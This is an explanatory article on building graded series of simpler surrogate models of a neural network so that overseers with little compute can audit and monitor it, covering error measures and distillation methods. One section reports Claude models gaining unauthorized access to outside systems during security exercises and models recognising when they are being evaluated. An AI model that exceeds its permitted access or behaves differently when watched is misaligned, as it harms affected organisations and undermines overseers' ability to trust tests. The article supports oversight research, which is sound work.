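# Graded approximations of a neural network for oversight with limited compute

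## What is a graded approximation, and why would an overseer want one?

A graded approximation of a neural network is a series of simpler models of that network, ordered from small and coarse to large and fine, each with a stated size and error. The full network is the target network. Any simpler model that stands in for it is a surrogate, and each surrogate in the series is a level. Users can choose a larger level for more accuracy or a smaller one to save compute. No single research programme goes by this name; the pieces come from interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained networks), formal verification and work on monitoring.

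The user of a graded approximation is an overseer, whoever has to find out what an AI system does and whether that is acceptable. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026) divides this job into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. All three take compute, and an overseer rarely has as much as the developer.

### The target network

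A neural network computes its output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies it by weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. The intermediate results are called activations and, unlike the weights, they change with every input. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

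Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained a small language model with 160 million parameters in 12 layers. It is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and it processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer produces 896 activations per token. A forward pass uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so this model performs about 320 million operations per token. (This count omits some of the arithmetic in attention, the step that moves information between tokens, which grows with the length of the text.) A model that uses a thousand times as many parameters per token needs about a thousand times the arithmetic.

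A language model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It is trained to lower a loss, nearly always the cross-entropy loss. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024) defines this loss as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Averaged over a text, it is also the storage per token that the text would need if it were encoded using the model's predictions, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). Nguyen's model reached a loss of 1.11 nats, about the same as always guessing among three equally likely tokens.

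The average is taken over the input distribution, which is the collection of inputs a network receives, each weighted by how often it occurs. Nguyen's input distribution was TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. The same network weights would presumably do much worse on text about tax law.

### Four levels of one language model

The coarsest level in this small example is a table of how often each token follows each short sequence of tokens in the training text. These sequences are called n-grams, where n is the number of tokens. If "the tired dog" occurs 50 times and "slept" follows it 20 times, the surrogate gives "slept" a probability of 40%.

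The next level up is a small imitator, which is a second network, perhaps a tenth of the size, trained to reproduce the target network's outputs. A replacement model, which is finer still, is the target network with some of its parts swapped for simpler ones. The last level is the full set of weights, which has zero error but simplifies nothing.

Nguyen's experiment amounts to a graded approximation inside the first of these levels. His rules extend ordinary counts slightly, because a rule can keep each token in the recent context, drop it, or treat it as a wildcard that matches anything. He measured how often the most probable token under a rule was also the network's, using about 22,000 tokens from stories outside the network's training data.

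| Tokens of context | Distinct rules | Agreement, best rule chosen afterwards | Agreement, one fixed backoff rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 13 | 54.3% | 48.7% |
| 5 | 89 | 68.8% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 378 | 78.0% | 56.7% |

The two columns of percentages mean quite different things. The backoff rule always uses the longest recent sequence that occurs in the training text, so anyone can apply it without ever running the network. For the other column Nguyen looked at the network's prediction first and then picked whichever rule came closest. With 378 rules to pick from, some of the rise to 78% is what one would expect from having more attempts. Nguyen is upfront about this and calls the result a description as opposed to an explanation: some rule usually fits after the fact, but nobody can yet say beforehand which one it will be. (Agreement on the top token is also only one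 of several ways to measure error.)

A surrogate has to imitate the network, which is different from modelling the text. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek et al., 2024) shows the difference in transformers that had to learn small artificial languages from examples in the prompt. It compares predictions by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with nothing in common. The large transformer's predictions were 0.36 away from the true language, 0.21 away from a plain count of three-token sequences in the prompt, and 0.16 away from a small trained model that reweighted such counts. Even the plain counts therefore predicted this transformer's output better than the correct grammar did.

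### Building, running and reading

People call a surrogate "simple" when it takes little compute to build, takes little compute to run, or is easy to read. A surrogate that does well on one of these measures can do very badly on another.

The coarsest level of the series, a table of word counts, can on paper be far bigger than the target network. For a vocabulary of 100,000 words, *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) puts the table for pairs at ten billion parameters and the table for triples at a million billion. Most triples never occur, so the zeros don't have to be stored, but full count tables over a modern training set would still take a great deal of computation. *Infini-gram* (2024) avoids this by building a sorted index of 5 trillion tokens of text and making the counts on demand, for sequences of any length. Nearly all of the computation happens once, when the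 index is built, and each query then takes milliseconds. The top prediction from these counts for the next token is right 47% of the time.

Reading effort is the limit that matters to a human auditor, and reducing it often takes more compute. A more readable surrogate can even take more compute to run than the target network. Nguyen's best-rule column, for example, gives the reader a one-line rule for each token, but finding the best of the 378 rules requires a full forward pass of the network, then looking up all the rules and comparing them.

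The same thing happens with simplified parts. If a component with 3,584 internal units, a normal number for a network of Nguyen's width, is replaced by one with 30,000 units, of which only a few dozen are active on any one token, a person has a few dozen units to look at instead of thousands. But in the plain version of this design, the computer must evaluate all 30,000 units to find the active ones, which takes about eight times the arithmetic. The easier inspection may well justify the extra compute.

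### Why not simply test the full network?

An overseer could instead skip the surrogates, run the target network on a large sample of inputs and look at what it does. Overseers do this all the time, and it works well for common behaviour, but rare failures take many more samples to find. If a failure occurs on a fraction p of inputs, the probability that n independent samples include no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, an overseer needs about 3/p samples, or 3 million runs for a one-in-a-million failure.

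Real failures can be much rarer than that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The exercises described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. A random sample of a million of those transcripts would have had about a 99% chance of missing all four.

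Instead of sampling, Anthropic scanned every transcript for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, about 2% of the total. The scan shows how a level that uses little compute can cover all the cases and leave a small remainder for a model that uses more, although the scan was not itself a surrogate of Claude. Knowing where to look also helps a great deal. An earlier search had found three of the incidents among about 141,000 transcripts from tests where internet access seemed possible, a rate of one in 47,000, compared with one in 120 million for the wide search.

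Another problem with testing is that models increasingly notice it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-deployment test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures, in which readouts from inside the model tied awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the behaviour changes, or in which direction. If it does change, more samples from the same test will not reveal it. The weights are the same whether or not the network recognises a test, which is one reason to want surrogates that come from the weights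 and not only from observed behaviour.

This does not show that surrogates do any better on rare inputs. Nguyen found that the more often a context had occurred in training, the closer the network's predictions came to the plain counts. For rare contexts, the match ranged from very good to none at all. An overseer who fits a surrogate to ordinary text may therefore get one that is accurate except on the rare inputs where problems arise.

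### Vaintrob's puzzle

The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob's essay *Dmitry's Koan* illustrates why it is hard to say how accurate a surrogate has to be. A large language model has a lower loss than the same network with random weights. Simple counts of word sequences achieve almost all of that improvement, yet nobody would say that the counts explain the model. Requiring an exact match doesn't solve the problem either, because an account that matched the model exactly would have to include its noise.

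Rough arithmetic supports the first half. A network with random weights assigns roughly equal probability to every word, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 words its loss is about 16.6 bits per word. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* (1996) gives typical perplexities for n-gram models on English of between 50 and several hundred. A perplexity of 50 means the same loss as choosing among 50 equally likely words, or 5.6 bits. Suppose a modern model would reach a perplexity of 20 on the same text, or 4.3 bits. Then the n-gram counts achieve 11.0 of the modern model's 12.3 bits of improvement over random weights, or 89%. Even compared with an impossible perfect predictor, whose loss would be zero, they would achieve 66% of the improvement. If the counts gave a perplexity of 300, the 89% would drop to 68%, so "almost all" is fair for good counts and an overstatement for poor ones.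 The share is this high because most of the improvement over random weights comes from learning which words are common and which tend to follow each other.

Simple statistics such as word counts predict a language model's output best early in training, before the model is good at much. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tried to predict the probabilities that language models give to words from each word's frequency, five-word counts, and how close the word's meaning is to the words before it. They tested some 1,400 snapshots of models in training, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. At their best, early in training, the three quantities together explained 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The fit then fell, most for the largest models, though it stayed above half. During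 this later period, the largest models also began to pull ahead on standard benchmarks.

Some of the missing part depends on much earlier text. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that models' predictions on web pages and Wikipedia articles kept improving with more context, up to about 10,000 characters, though for poetry the gains seemed to level off. Passages that long almost never repeat, so there are no repeats to count. The gains from such distant context reduce average loss only slightly and come late in training.

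Nguyen trained five copies of his model on the same stories, each in a different order. The copies agreed closely after some seven-token sequences but gave quite different predictions after others, and he suggests treating those predictions as noise. An exact account of any one copy would have to cover them too, even though reshuffling the stories would have changed them.

An overseer has another reason to distrust the share of loss as a target. Suppose a network does something alarming at one token in a million, and a surrogate without this behaviour has 10 extra bits of loss at each of those tokens. Its average loss rises by 0.00001 bits, which is less than a millionth of an improvement of 12 bits. A surrogate could therefore account for 99.999% of the improvement and still lack the one behaviour the overseer was looking for.

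How precisely a surrogate needs to approximate a network depends on what the surrogate is for. Someone who wants to estimate how far a model could compress children's stories can get a decent first answer from counts. Someone who wants to know whether the model will use a password it comes across needs a surrogate detailed enough to represent passwords and what the network does with them, but it can be crude about nearly everything else. Researchers disagree about how much of a network a surrogate must capture before anyone should rely on it, but they can't answer that question without specifying a purpose.

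## How is the error of an approximation measured?

The measured error of a surrogate depends on what one compares, on which inputs, and against which baseline. For example, one surrogate for a single layer of GPT-4, described below, scores 98% on one common measure and 10% on another, even though both figures come from the same loss.

### Comparing outputs

The agreement rate is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the target network have the same top answer:

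agreement = (inputs with the same top answer) / (all inputs)

Nguyen scored n-gram rules this way. The calculation uses only the top answers. If the network gives "yes" a probability of 51% and the surrogate gives it 99%, they agree fully, but if the surrogate gives it 49%, they can disagree fully. The rate also depends on how hard the inputs are. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports 50% agreement for a replacement model of an 18-layer language model, measured only on tokens that the language model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easy ones. The rate would presumably be higher on ordinary text.

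Cross-entropy loss takes the probabilities into account. The usual figure is the extra loss, meaning the surrogate's loss minus the network's on the same text:

extra loss = average of [−ln q(next token)] − average of [−ln p(next token)]

Here p is the network's probability for the token that actually came next and q is the surrogate's. The extra loss can miss differences between the two models because it compares each one only with the text. Suppose that after some phrase the next word is A half the time and B half the time. The network gives A 80% and B 20%, while the surrogate gives A 20% and B 80%. Both have an average loss of 0.92 nats, so the extra loss is zero, even though their top predictions always differ.

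KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares the two sets of probabilities directly. For one input it is a sum over every token v in the vocabulary, and researchers then average it over inputs:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )

In the example, the KL divergence is 0.8 · ln 4 + 0.2 · ln ¼, or 0.83 nats. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the network's probabilities matched the true frequencies in the text, the extra loss would equal the KL divergence. The two measures differ where the network is wrong about the text, and an overseer particularly needs a surrogate that copies those mistakes.

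By Pinsker's inequality, KL also bounds the difference between the two models' probabilities for any set of outputs on a given input. The difference is at most √(KL/2), so a KL of 0.02 nats limits it to 10 percentage points.

KL divergence is asymmetric. If the network gives some token a 5% chance and the surrogate gives it none, the KL is infinite. If the surrogate gives 5% to a token that the network would never produce, and is otherwise right, the KL is only about 0.05 nats. Penalising missed behaviours far more than invented ones probably suits an overseer, but someone who has to follow up false alarms may want to compute the KL in both directions. KL also doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so replacing "large" with "big" can increase it as much as replacing "deny" with "allow".

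### Comparing internal values

When a surrogate imitates one part of a network, one can compare the part's output y with the imitation ŷ. The standard measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, also called the normalized mean squared error:

fraction unexplained = average of ‖y − ŷ‖² / average of ‖y − ȳ‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, and ȳ is the part's average output. A score of 0 means a perfect copy, and a score of 1 means the approximation is no better than always giving the average. Scores above 1 are possible. "Explained variance" is 1 minus this fraction.

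The division makes errors comparable across different parts of a network. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) found that the typical size of the outputs varied about 13-fold between parts of one image generator. Without the division, the squared errors of equally good imitations of those parts would differ by a factor of about 170.

The weakness of this measure is that large internal values may have little effect on the output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment that split a language model's internal representations of concepts into a small component, with 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping in another concept's small component brought that concept into the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. A surrogate that reproduced only the remainder would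 have an excellent score, about 0.07, but would have lost most of what affected the answer.

The survey also describes the opposite case, in which the direction with the most variance at one site had no detectable function after the first token. A surrogate trained to reconstruct the internal values still used 593 of its units for that direction, while a version trained on the network's final output used two.

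### Loss recovered and compute recovered

An extra loss of 0.4 nats is hard to interpret on its own. Many papers therefore put it on a scale from 0 to 100%, using a deliberately bad model as the zero point:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − surrogate's loss) / (baseline loss − network's loss)

The baseline is usually the same network with the imitated part deleted, meaning that its output is set to zero. Suppose the network has a loss of 2.0 nats and the network with the surrogate inserted has a loss of 2.4. With invented losses for three baselines, the same surrogate scores as follows:

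| Baseline | Baseline loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Part deleted | 12.0 | 96% |
| Part always gives its average output | 5.0 | 87% |
| A much smaller language model | 2.5 | 20% |

Deletion makes the surrogate look good because it can damage the network so badly that almost any surrogate is a big improvement. Later layers receive values unlike any in training, and the resulting loss of 12.0 nats is worse than the 11.5 nats from guessing uniformly among 100,000 tokens. A surrogate that raised the loss to 4.0 nats would still recover 80%, though its predictions would be as uncertain as a choice among 55 tokens instead of 7. Shi and colleagues point out that some published scores use deletion and others use the average output, so they can't be compared without conversion.

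Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, proposed comparing the surrogate's loss with that of language models trained on less compute. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal values at one point as a combination of a few active units, called latents, chosen from a very large set. The one they trained on GPT-4 had 16 million latents and covered one layer, five sixths of the way through the network. When they replaced the real values with its reconstruction, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Yet the same autoencoder avoided 98.2% of the rise in loss that deleting the values would cause. If deletion raised the loss by 10 nats, the remaining 1.8% would be 0.18 nats.

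A small extra loss can correspond to that much compute because training has steeply diminishing returns. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, define pretraining compute recovered as the share of the target network's training at which it had only reached the surrogate's loss. For their network, a small language model with 67 million parameters, the conversion works out like this:

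| Loss in nats | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|
| 2.71 (the full network) | 100% |
| 2.72 | 82% |
| 2.84 | 27% |
| 2.94 | 12% |
| 3.02 | 8% |

An extra 0.01 nats costs 18% of the compute, and an extra 0.31 costs 92%.

I would not call this scale neutral either, but it is a much better guide than loss recovered.

The conversion needs the network's training curve, which an outside overseer of a closed model normally doesn't have. As Bushnaq and colleagues note, comparing scores between networks also assumes that developers trained them about equally efficiently. If a developer keeps training long after the loss has flattened out, even a tiny error will count as losing most of the compute. A surrogate that scores 10% may also differ from the network as it was a tenth of the way through training, because it may have kept some abilities that came late and lost some that came early.

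### Errors of a part and errors of the whole

Reconstruction error is how far a simplified part's output is from the output of the part it imitates, given the same input. Replacement error is how much the whole network's output changes when the simplified parts replace the originals. The fraction of variance unexplained usually measures reconstruction error, while KL divergence, extra loss and agreement can measure replacement error.

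A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a low replacement error. The largest replacement model of the 18-layer network in *Circuit Tracing* had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, averaged over layers, but only the 50% agreement mentioned above. This is partly because some small errors fall on values that matter a great deal, and partly because researchers train the simplified parts on the original network's internal values. When several simplified parts are used together, the later ones receive slightly wrong values from the earlier ones, and they weren't trained on such values.

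Reconstruction error can still be a useful guide within one family of surrogates. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error followed a clean power law with both KL and extra loss when they changed only the size of the autoencoder. In some cases, this relationship did not hold when they changed the number of active latents after training. Their design also had a lower extra loss than an older one at the same reconstruction error. An overseer can therefore use reconstruction error to choose between sizes of one design, but should measure replacement error before choosing between designs.

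All of these figures are normally averages over some set of inputs. The worst-case error is the largest error on any input in the set, and a good average puts only a weak limit on it. If the average KL is 0.01 nats, at most 1% of inputs can have a KL of 1 nat or more, and at most one in a thousand can have 10 or more. A surrogate that runs on a million inputs could therefore still make a thousand of these very large errors. A high percentile, such as the error that only one input in a thousand exceeds, is a compromise between the average and the worst case that takes little extra computation to report.

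Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far apart average and worst cases can be, although they varied the surrogate and not the input. Their method splits a network's weights into thousands of simple pieces and predicts which pieces each input doesn't need. In principle, one should be able to remove any combination of the unneeded pieces. When they removed random amounts of them, the loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.84 nats. They then had an optimizer search for the most harmful combination. After 20 steps of search the KL was 0.83 nats, after 80 steps 3.8, and after 320 steps 40. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a KL of at most 10.8, so the worst combinations were far worse than knowing nothing. Even 40 is only a lower limit on the worst case, because a longer search might find something worse. (Bushnaq and colleagues add that complete robustness to such a search wouldn't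 necessarily be desirable.)

### How layer errors add up

A simple calculation limits the replacement error of a whole network if one knows enough about each layer. Suppose the network has n layers, f₁ to fₙ, and the surrogate replaces them with g₁ to gₙ. Both start from the same input. Let xₖ be the network's internal state after layer k, zₖ the surrogate's, and dₖ the distance between the two. Two assumptions are needed:

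- On the states that the surrogate actually reaches, gₖ differs from fₖ by at most eₖ.
- Each original layer stretches differences by at most a factor L. If two inputs to the layer are 1 apart, its outputs are at most L apart.

Now consider what the original layer fₖ would have done with the surrogate's state. This splits the new distance into two pieces:

dₖ ≤ ‖fₖ(xₖ₋₁) − fₖ(zₖ₋₁)‖ + ‖fₖ(zₖ₋₁) − gₖ(zₖ₋₁)‖ ≤ L · dₖ₋₁ + eₖ

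The old difference grows by at most a factor L, and the layer adds at most eₖ of its own. Since d₀ is zero, repeating the step for every layer gives

dₙ ≤ e₁Lⁿ⁻¹ + e₂Lⁿ⁻² + … + eₙ

An error in the first layer therefore counts the most, because every later layer can stretch it. With an error of 0.01 in each layer, the limit depends enormously on L:

| Stretch L | 3 layers | 12 layers | 48 layers |
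|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 1.1 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 41 | 2.8 trillion |

If the internal states have a length of about 1, no two of them can be more than about 2 apart, so a limit of 41 is useless because it allows any output. When L is below 1, each layer shrinks the earlier errors, and the total never exceeds e/(1 − L). But transformer layers add their result to their input, so differences can easily grow.

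Measured reconstruction errors can't validly be put into this formula. They are averages, but the formula requires maximums, which can only be established by a proof about every input. Researchers also usually measure these errors on the original network's states, not the surrogate's. This second problem can be fixed, because the same argument works with errors on the original states if L is the most that the surrogate's layers stretch differences.

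The limit is also very pessimistic, because it assumes that each error points in exactly the direction that all later layers stretch most. Most of the pessimism comes from assuming this maximum stretch at every layer. Errors in unrelated directions also partly cancel, but this makes less difference. If the errors were all at right angles to each other and every layer still doubled them, the limit for twelve layers would be about 24 instead of 41.

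### Measured drift in an image model

Mazur and colleagues measured what happens in practice in FLUX.1 schnell, a model that makes a picture from a text prompt by starting with random noise and cleaning it up in four passes. In each pass, 19 blocks process the image and the text in separate streams, then 38 blocks process them together. The researchers replaced the MLPs, the parts of a block that process each position separately, in the first 16 blocks and left the rest of the model unchanged. Each of these blocks has one MLP for the image and one for the text, so there were 32 replacements. A signal goes through 16 modified blocks in succession per pass, and 64 over the four passes.

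Individually, the replacements left 4 to 30% of the variance unexplained for the image stream and 0.1 to 1.1% for the text stream. The researchers then ran all 32 together on 512 prompts and compared the final latents, the compressed form of the picture, with those of the original model. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions, was 0.784. The mean squared error averaged 0.479 across prompts, with a median of 0.431, so some prompts had considerably larger errors than the typical one.

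If the two sets of latents are about equally long, a cosine of 0.784 means that their squared difference is 2 × (1 − 0.784), or 43%, of the original's squared length. This is more than the 30% error of the worst single replacement, although the percentages don't have quite the same denominator. But it is far less than the worst-case formula allows. With an L of 2, an error in the first block could grow 32,768-fold by the end of the sixteenth. The pictures kept their composition, object placement and general style, and differed mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. Mazur and colleagues consider this good enough for studying circuits, but an overseer who wants to know whether the model will draw a particular small logo would need a closer approximation.

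A second measurement indicates roughly how much the errors grow. The researchers built a version that adds back each replacement's stored remainder, so that only rounding errors separate it from the original. They used this version in one of the four passes at a time. The mean squared error was 0.00008 when they used it in the last pass and 0.025, about 300 times as large, when they used it in the first, with three more passes to follow. The corresponding distance is about 18 times as large, which means it grows by a factor of about 2.6 per pass, assuming that rounding introduces a similar error in each pass. Differences therefore grow by a factor of two or three over an entire pass, not at every layer.

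### Scores for attribution graphs

Adding back the remainder makes a surrogate's output exact on one input, so output error can no longer distinguish a good surrogate from a bad one. Researchers instead measure how much the remainder contributes to the output. They do this on an attribution graph, a diagram of how a replacement model computes one output on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active units of the simplified parts (called features), the remainders (called error nodes) and the output. Each edge is the direct effect of one node on another.

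Ameisen and colleagues first ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of shares, the total influence of one node on another, over paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Two scores follow from it:

- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that runs from the input tokens through features only. Tracing backwards from the output, every path ends either at an input token or at an error node, so this equals the total influence of the input tokens.
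- The completeness score is the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the output.

Suppose every node gets 20% of its input from error nodes, and every path from input to output has three steps. Completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51, because a path counts only if it avoids error nodes at every step. This explains why two designs in *Circuit Tracing* had similar completeness but different replacement scores on one example prompt. The design whose features can write to many later layers had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while the design with separate features for each layer had 0.78 and 0.37. On another prompt, their average path lengths were 2.3 and 3.7 steps. Raising the first prompt's completeness scores to the power of these lengths gives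 0.60 and 0.40, close to its actual replacement scores.

The scores can also grade successively smaller versions of one graph if we count everything removed as error. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. A reader can choose among these versions much as an overseer would choose a level of approximation.

Both scores measure shares of influence, not accuracy. Two strong effects that cancel out still count as a lot of influence, and a feature counts as explained even if nobody can tell what it represents. The graphs also hold attention fixed, so they leave out any influence a node has on where the model attends. Shi and colleagues warn against treating the missing part of a replacement score as unexplained variance. In the 18-layer example, the missing part is 39%, while the unexplained variance is about 11.5%.

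Scores from different papers also need to be compared with care. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents software for building such models, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for two small language models. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses the same two names but counts only features that its method has sorted into groups, which is a stricter test. Input length also matters. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), both scores rose with conversation length across 300 test conversations, possibly because longer conversations spread the computation over more features. A higher score on a longer prompt may therefore not reflect a better surrogate.

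## Can a small readable model be trained to imitate a network?

For small networks whose inputs mean something to a person, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, a readable model with about ten rules can match the network's answer on roughly nine inputs out of ten. The method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another:

1. Choose a class of readable models, such as linear formulas, decision trees or lists of if-then rules.
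2. Collect inputs and run the target network on them. The network's answers, right or wrong, become the labels.
3. Fit a model from the chosen class to these labels.
4. Measure how often it disagrees with the network on fresh inputs, and record its size.
5. Repeat with other size limits to get the other levels.

None of these steps needs access to the weights, so an outsider can do this to a closed network.

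### Craven and Shavlik's extracted trees

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the input, with an answer at the end of each path. The idea of fitting one to a network dates back to the 1990s, when Craven and Shavlik published *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Ordinary tree learning runs short of data because each test divides the examples into smaller groups, leaving few for the lower tests. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, generates random new inputs that satisfy all the tests higher up on the path, then runs the network to label them. It uses at least 1,000 examples to choose each test.

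TREPAN expands the tree where the expected gain in agreement is largest. It gives each unfinished branch a score:

score = (share of inputs that reach the branch) × (1 − agreement with the network there)

A branch that 20% of inputs reach, with 90% agreement, scores 0.02. A branch that 5% reach, with 50% agreement, scores 0.025, so it comes first. This scoring is a sensible way to improve average agreement, but a branch that one input in a million reaches can never score above 0.000001. An overseer who cares about rare, serious failures could multiply the score by the harm a mistake on that branch would do.

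Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 tests and compared them with trees that C4.5, a standard algorithm, had learned directly from the data:

| Task | Agreement with network | Network accuracy | Extracted tree accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Tests in extracted tree / C4.5 tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 12 / 18 |
| Gene promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 9 / 11 |
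| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 10 / 155 |
| Votes in Congress | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 11 / 20 |

The extracted trees were more accurate on all four tasks, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. This is probably because the network smooths out noise in the data and can label as many extra examples as the algorithm needs, whereas the heart disease data, for example, covered only 303 patients. The extracted trees often used more complicated tests, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold", so counting the tests somewhat understates the trees' complexity.

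### Size sets the level

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, define an explanation as a surrogate with nearly the smallest possible error and a complexity below a fixed limit. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) instead puts both into one objective. In Fossemò and colleagues' notation, the task is to find the surrogate T that minimises

L(T, f, A) + λ · Ω(T)

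Here L is the error T makes in imitating the network f on a region A of possible inputs. Ω is the complexity of T, such as the number of tests in a tree, rules in a list or non-zero terms in a formula. The number λ sets how heavily complexity is penalized. A large λ gives a small, crude surrogate, and lowering λ step by step gives the finer levels.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) distills networks that steer five simulated drones into decision trees. The drones move on a grid, exchange messages and try to reach three targets. Trees with a maximum depth of 10, 12, 15 and 20 tests chose the same action as the network 91.2%, 95.4%, 97.9% and 98.3% of the time, respectively. The trees of depth 15 contain about 1,800 tests each, and those of depth 20 about 4,200. Increasing the depth from 15 to 20 therefore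 adds about 2,400 tests to remove 0.4 percentage points of disagreement, which is worthwhile only if λ is below one percentage point per 6,000 tests.

The full tree has 1,800 tests, which is more than anyone will read, so Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors extract the parts that lead to likely collisions, which have 8 to 15 tests. The full tree is mainly useful for automated checking, which is far easier to do on the tree than on the network.

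The choice of inputs mattered more than depth. With the 14 raw numbers each drone observes, a tree of depth 15 matched the network only 78.2% of the time. The figure rose to 97.9% when Farooq and Iqbal supplied 50 features of their own design, such as the distance to the nearest target. Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, points out that rule lists and small trees only work as explanations if their inputs correspond to things the user recognises. This is a big obstacle for language models, because a rule about whether the 212th token is "not" would be easy to read but explain very little.

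Larger surrogates aren't always more accurate. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, imitated a network that reconfigures a power grid. A tree with 100 leaves matched the network's first choice in 78.3% of test states, while a forest of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes matched it in only 63.3%. The training labels were drawn at random from the network's output probabilities, and Dmitruka and Freivalds think the forest may have averaged over inconsistent labels. Levels of approximation should therefore be ordered by measured error, not by size alone.

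### Local surrogates and coverage

The trees above are global surrogates, meant to imitate the network on all relevant inputs. A local surrogate imitates it only near one input. LIME, the best-known method, makes perhaps 1,000 variants of an input, for example by deleting words. It then runs the network on each variant and fits a simple model to the results. The objective is the same as before, except that the region A shrinks to a small neighbourhood of one input.

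Imitating the network is much easier over a smaller region of inputs. Suppose the network computes x² and the surrogate is a straight line. A line fitted to inputs within 0.1 of x = 1 leaves 0.07% of the variance unexplained, compared with 6% for inputs within 1 and 38% for inputs within 3. At a fixed complexity, wider coverage therefore lowers fidelity, and restoring the fidelity takes a more complex surrogate.

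*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that small readable models are worse at imitating more complex networks. On five datasets, the local fidelity of linear surrogates (how closely they match the network near a given input) fell steeply as the networks grew. Small decision trees did somewhat better, but their fidelity levelled off or declined once the networks had two or three layers.

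*Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting the share of test cases where the local fit is acceptable and marking the regions where the global surrogate is unreliable. *ExplainReduce* (2025) generates many local surrogates and keeps a small set that together serve as a global explanation. The hybrid models in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) handle some inputs with readable rules and send the rest to the full network. This design suits an overseer with little compute if the rules for sending inputs to the full network are reliable.

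### Polynomials instead of trees

*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) calculates a surrogate directly from an MLP's weights, without sampling. The earlier *NN2Poly* (2021) also turned networks into polynomials, using a Taylor expansion at each layer. The degree of the polynomial sets the level of approximation. Degree 1 gives a linear formula, and degree 2 adds the products of all pairs of inputs.

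For degree 1, the best formula βᵀx + α has the usual least-squares solution:

β = Cov[x]⁻¹ · Cov[f(x), x]
α = E[f(x)] − βᵀE[x]

Normally one would estimate these averages from samples. Belrose and Rigg assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution, or a mixture of several, with a known mean and covariance. Each hidden unit then receives a normally distributed sum y, and a result called Stein's lemma gives the covariance of its output φ(y) with any input xⱼ:

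Cov[φ(y), xⱼ] = Cov[y, xⱼ] · E[φ′(y)]

The average slope E[φ′(y)] has an exact formula for common choices of φ. For degree 2, the method treats every product of two inputs as an extra input and then solves the same kind of problem.

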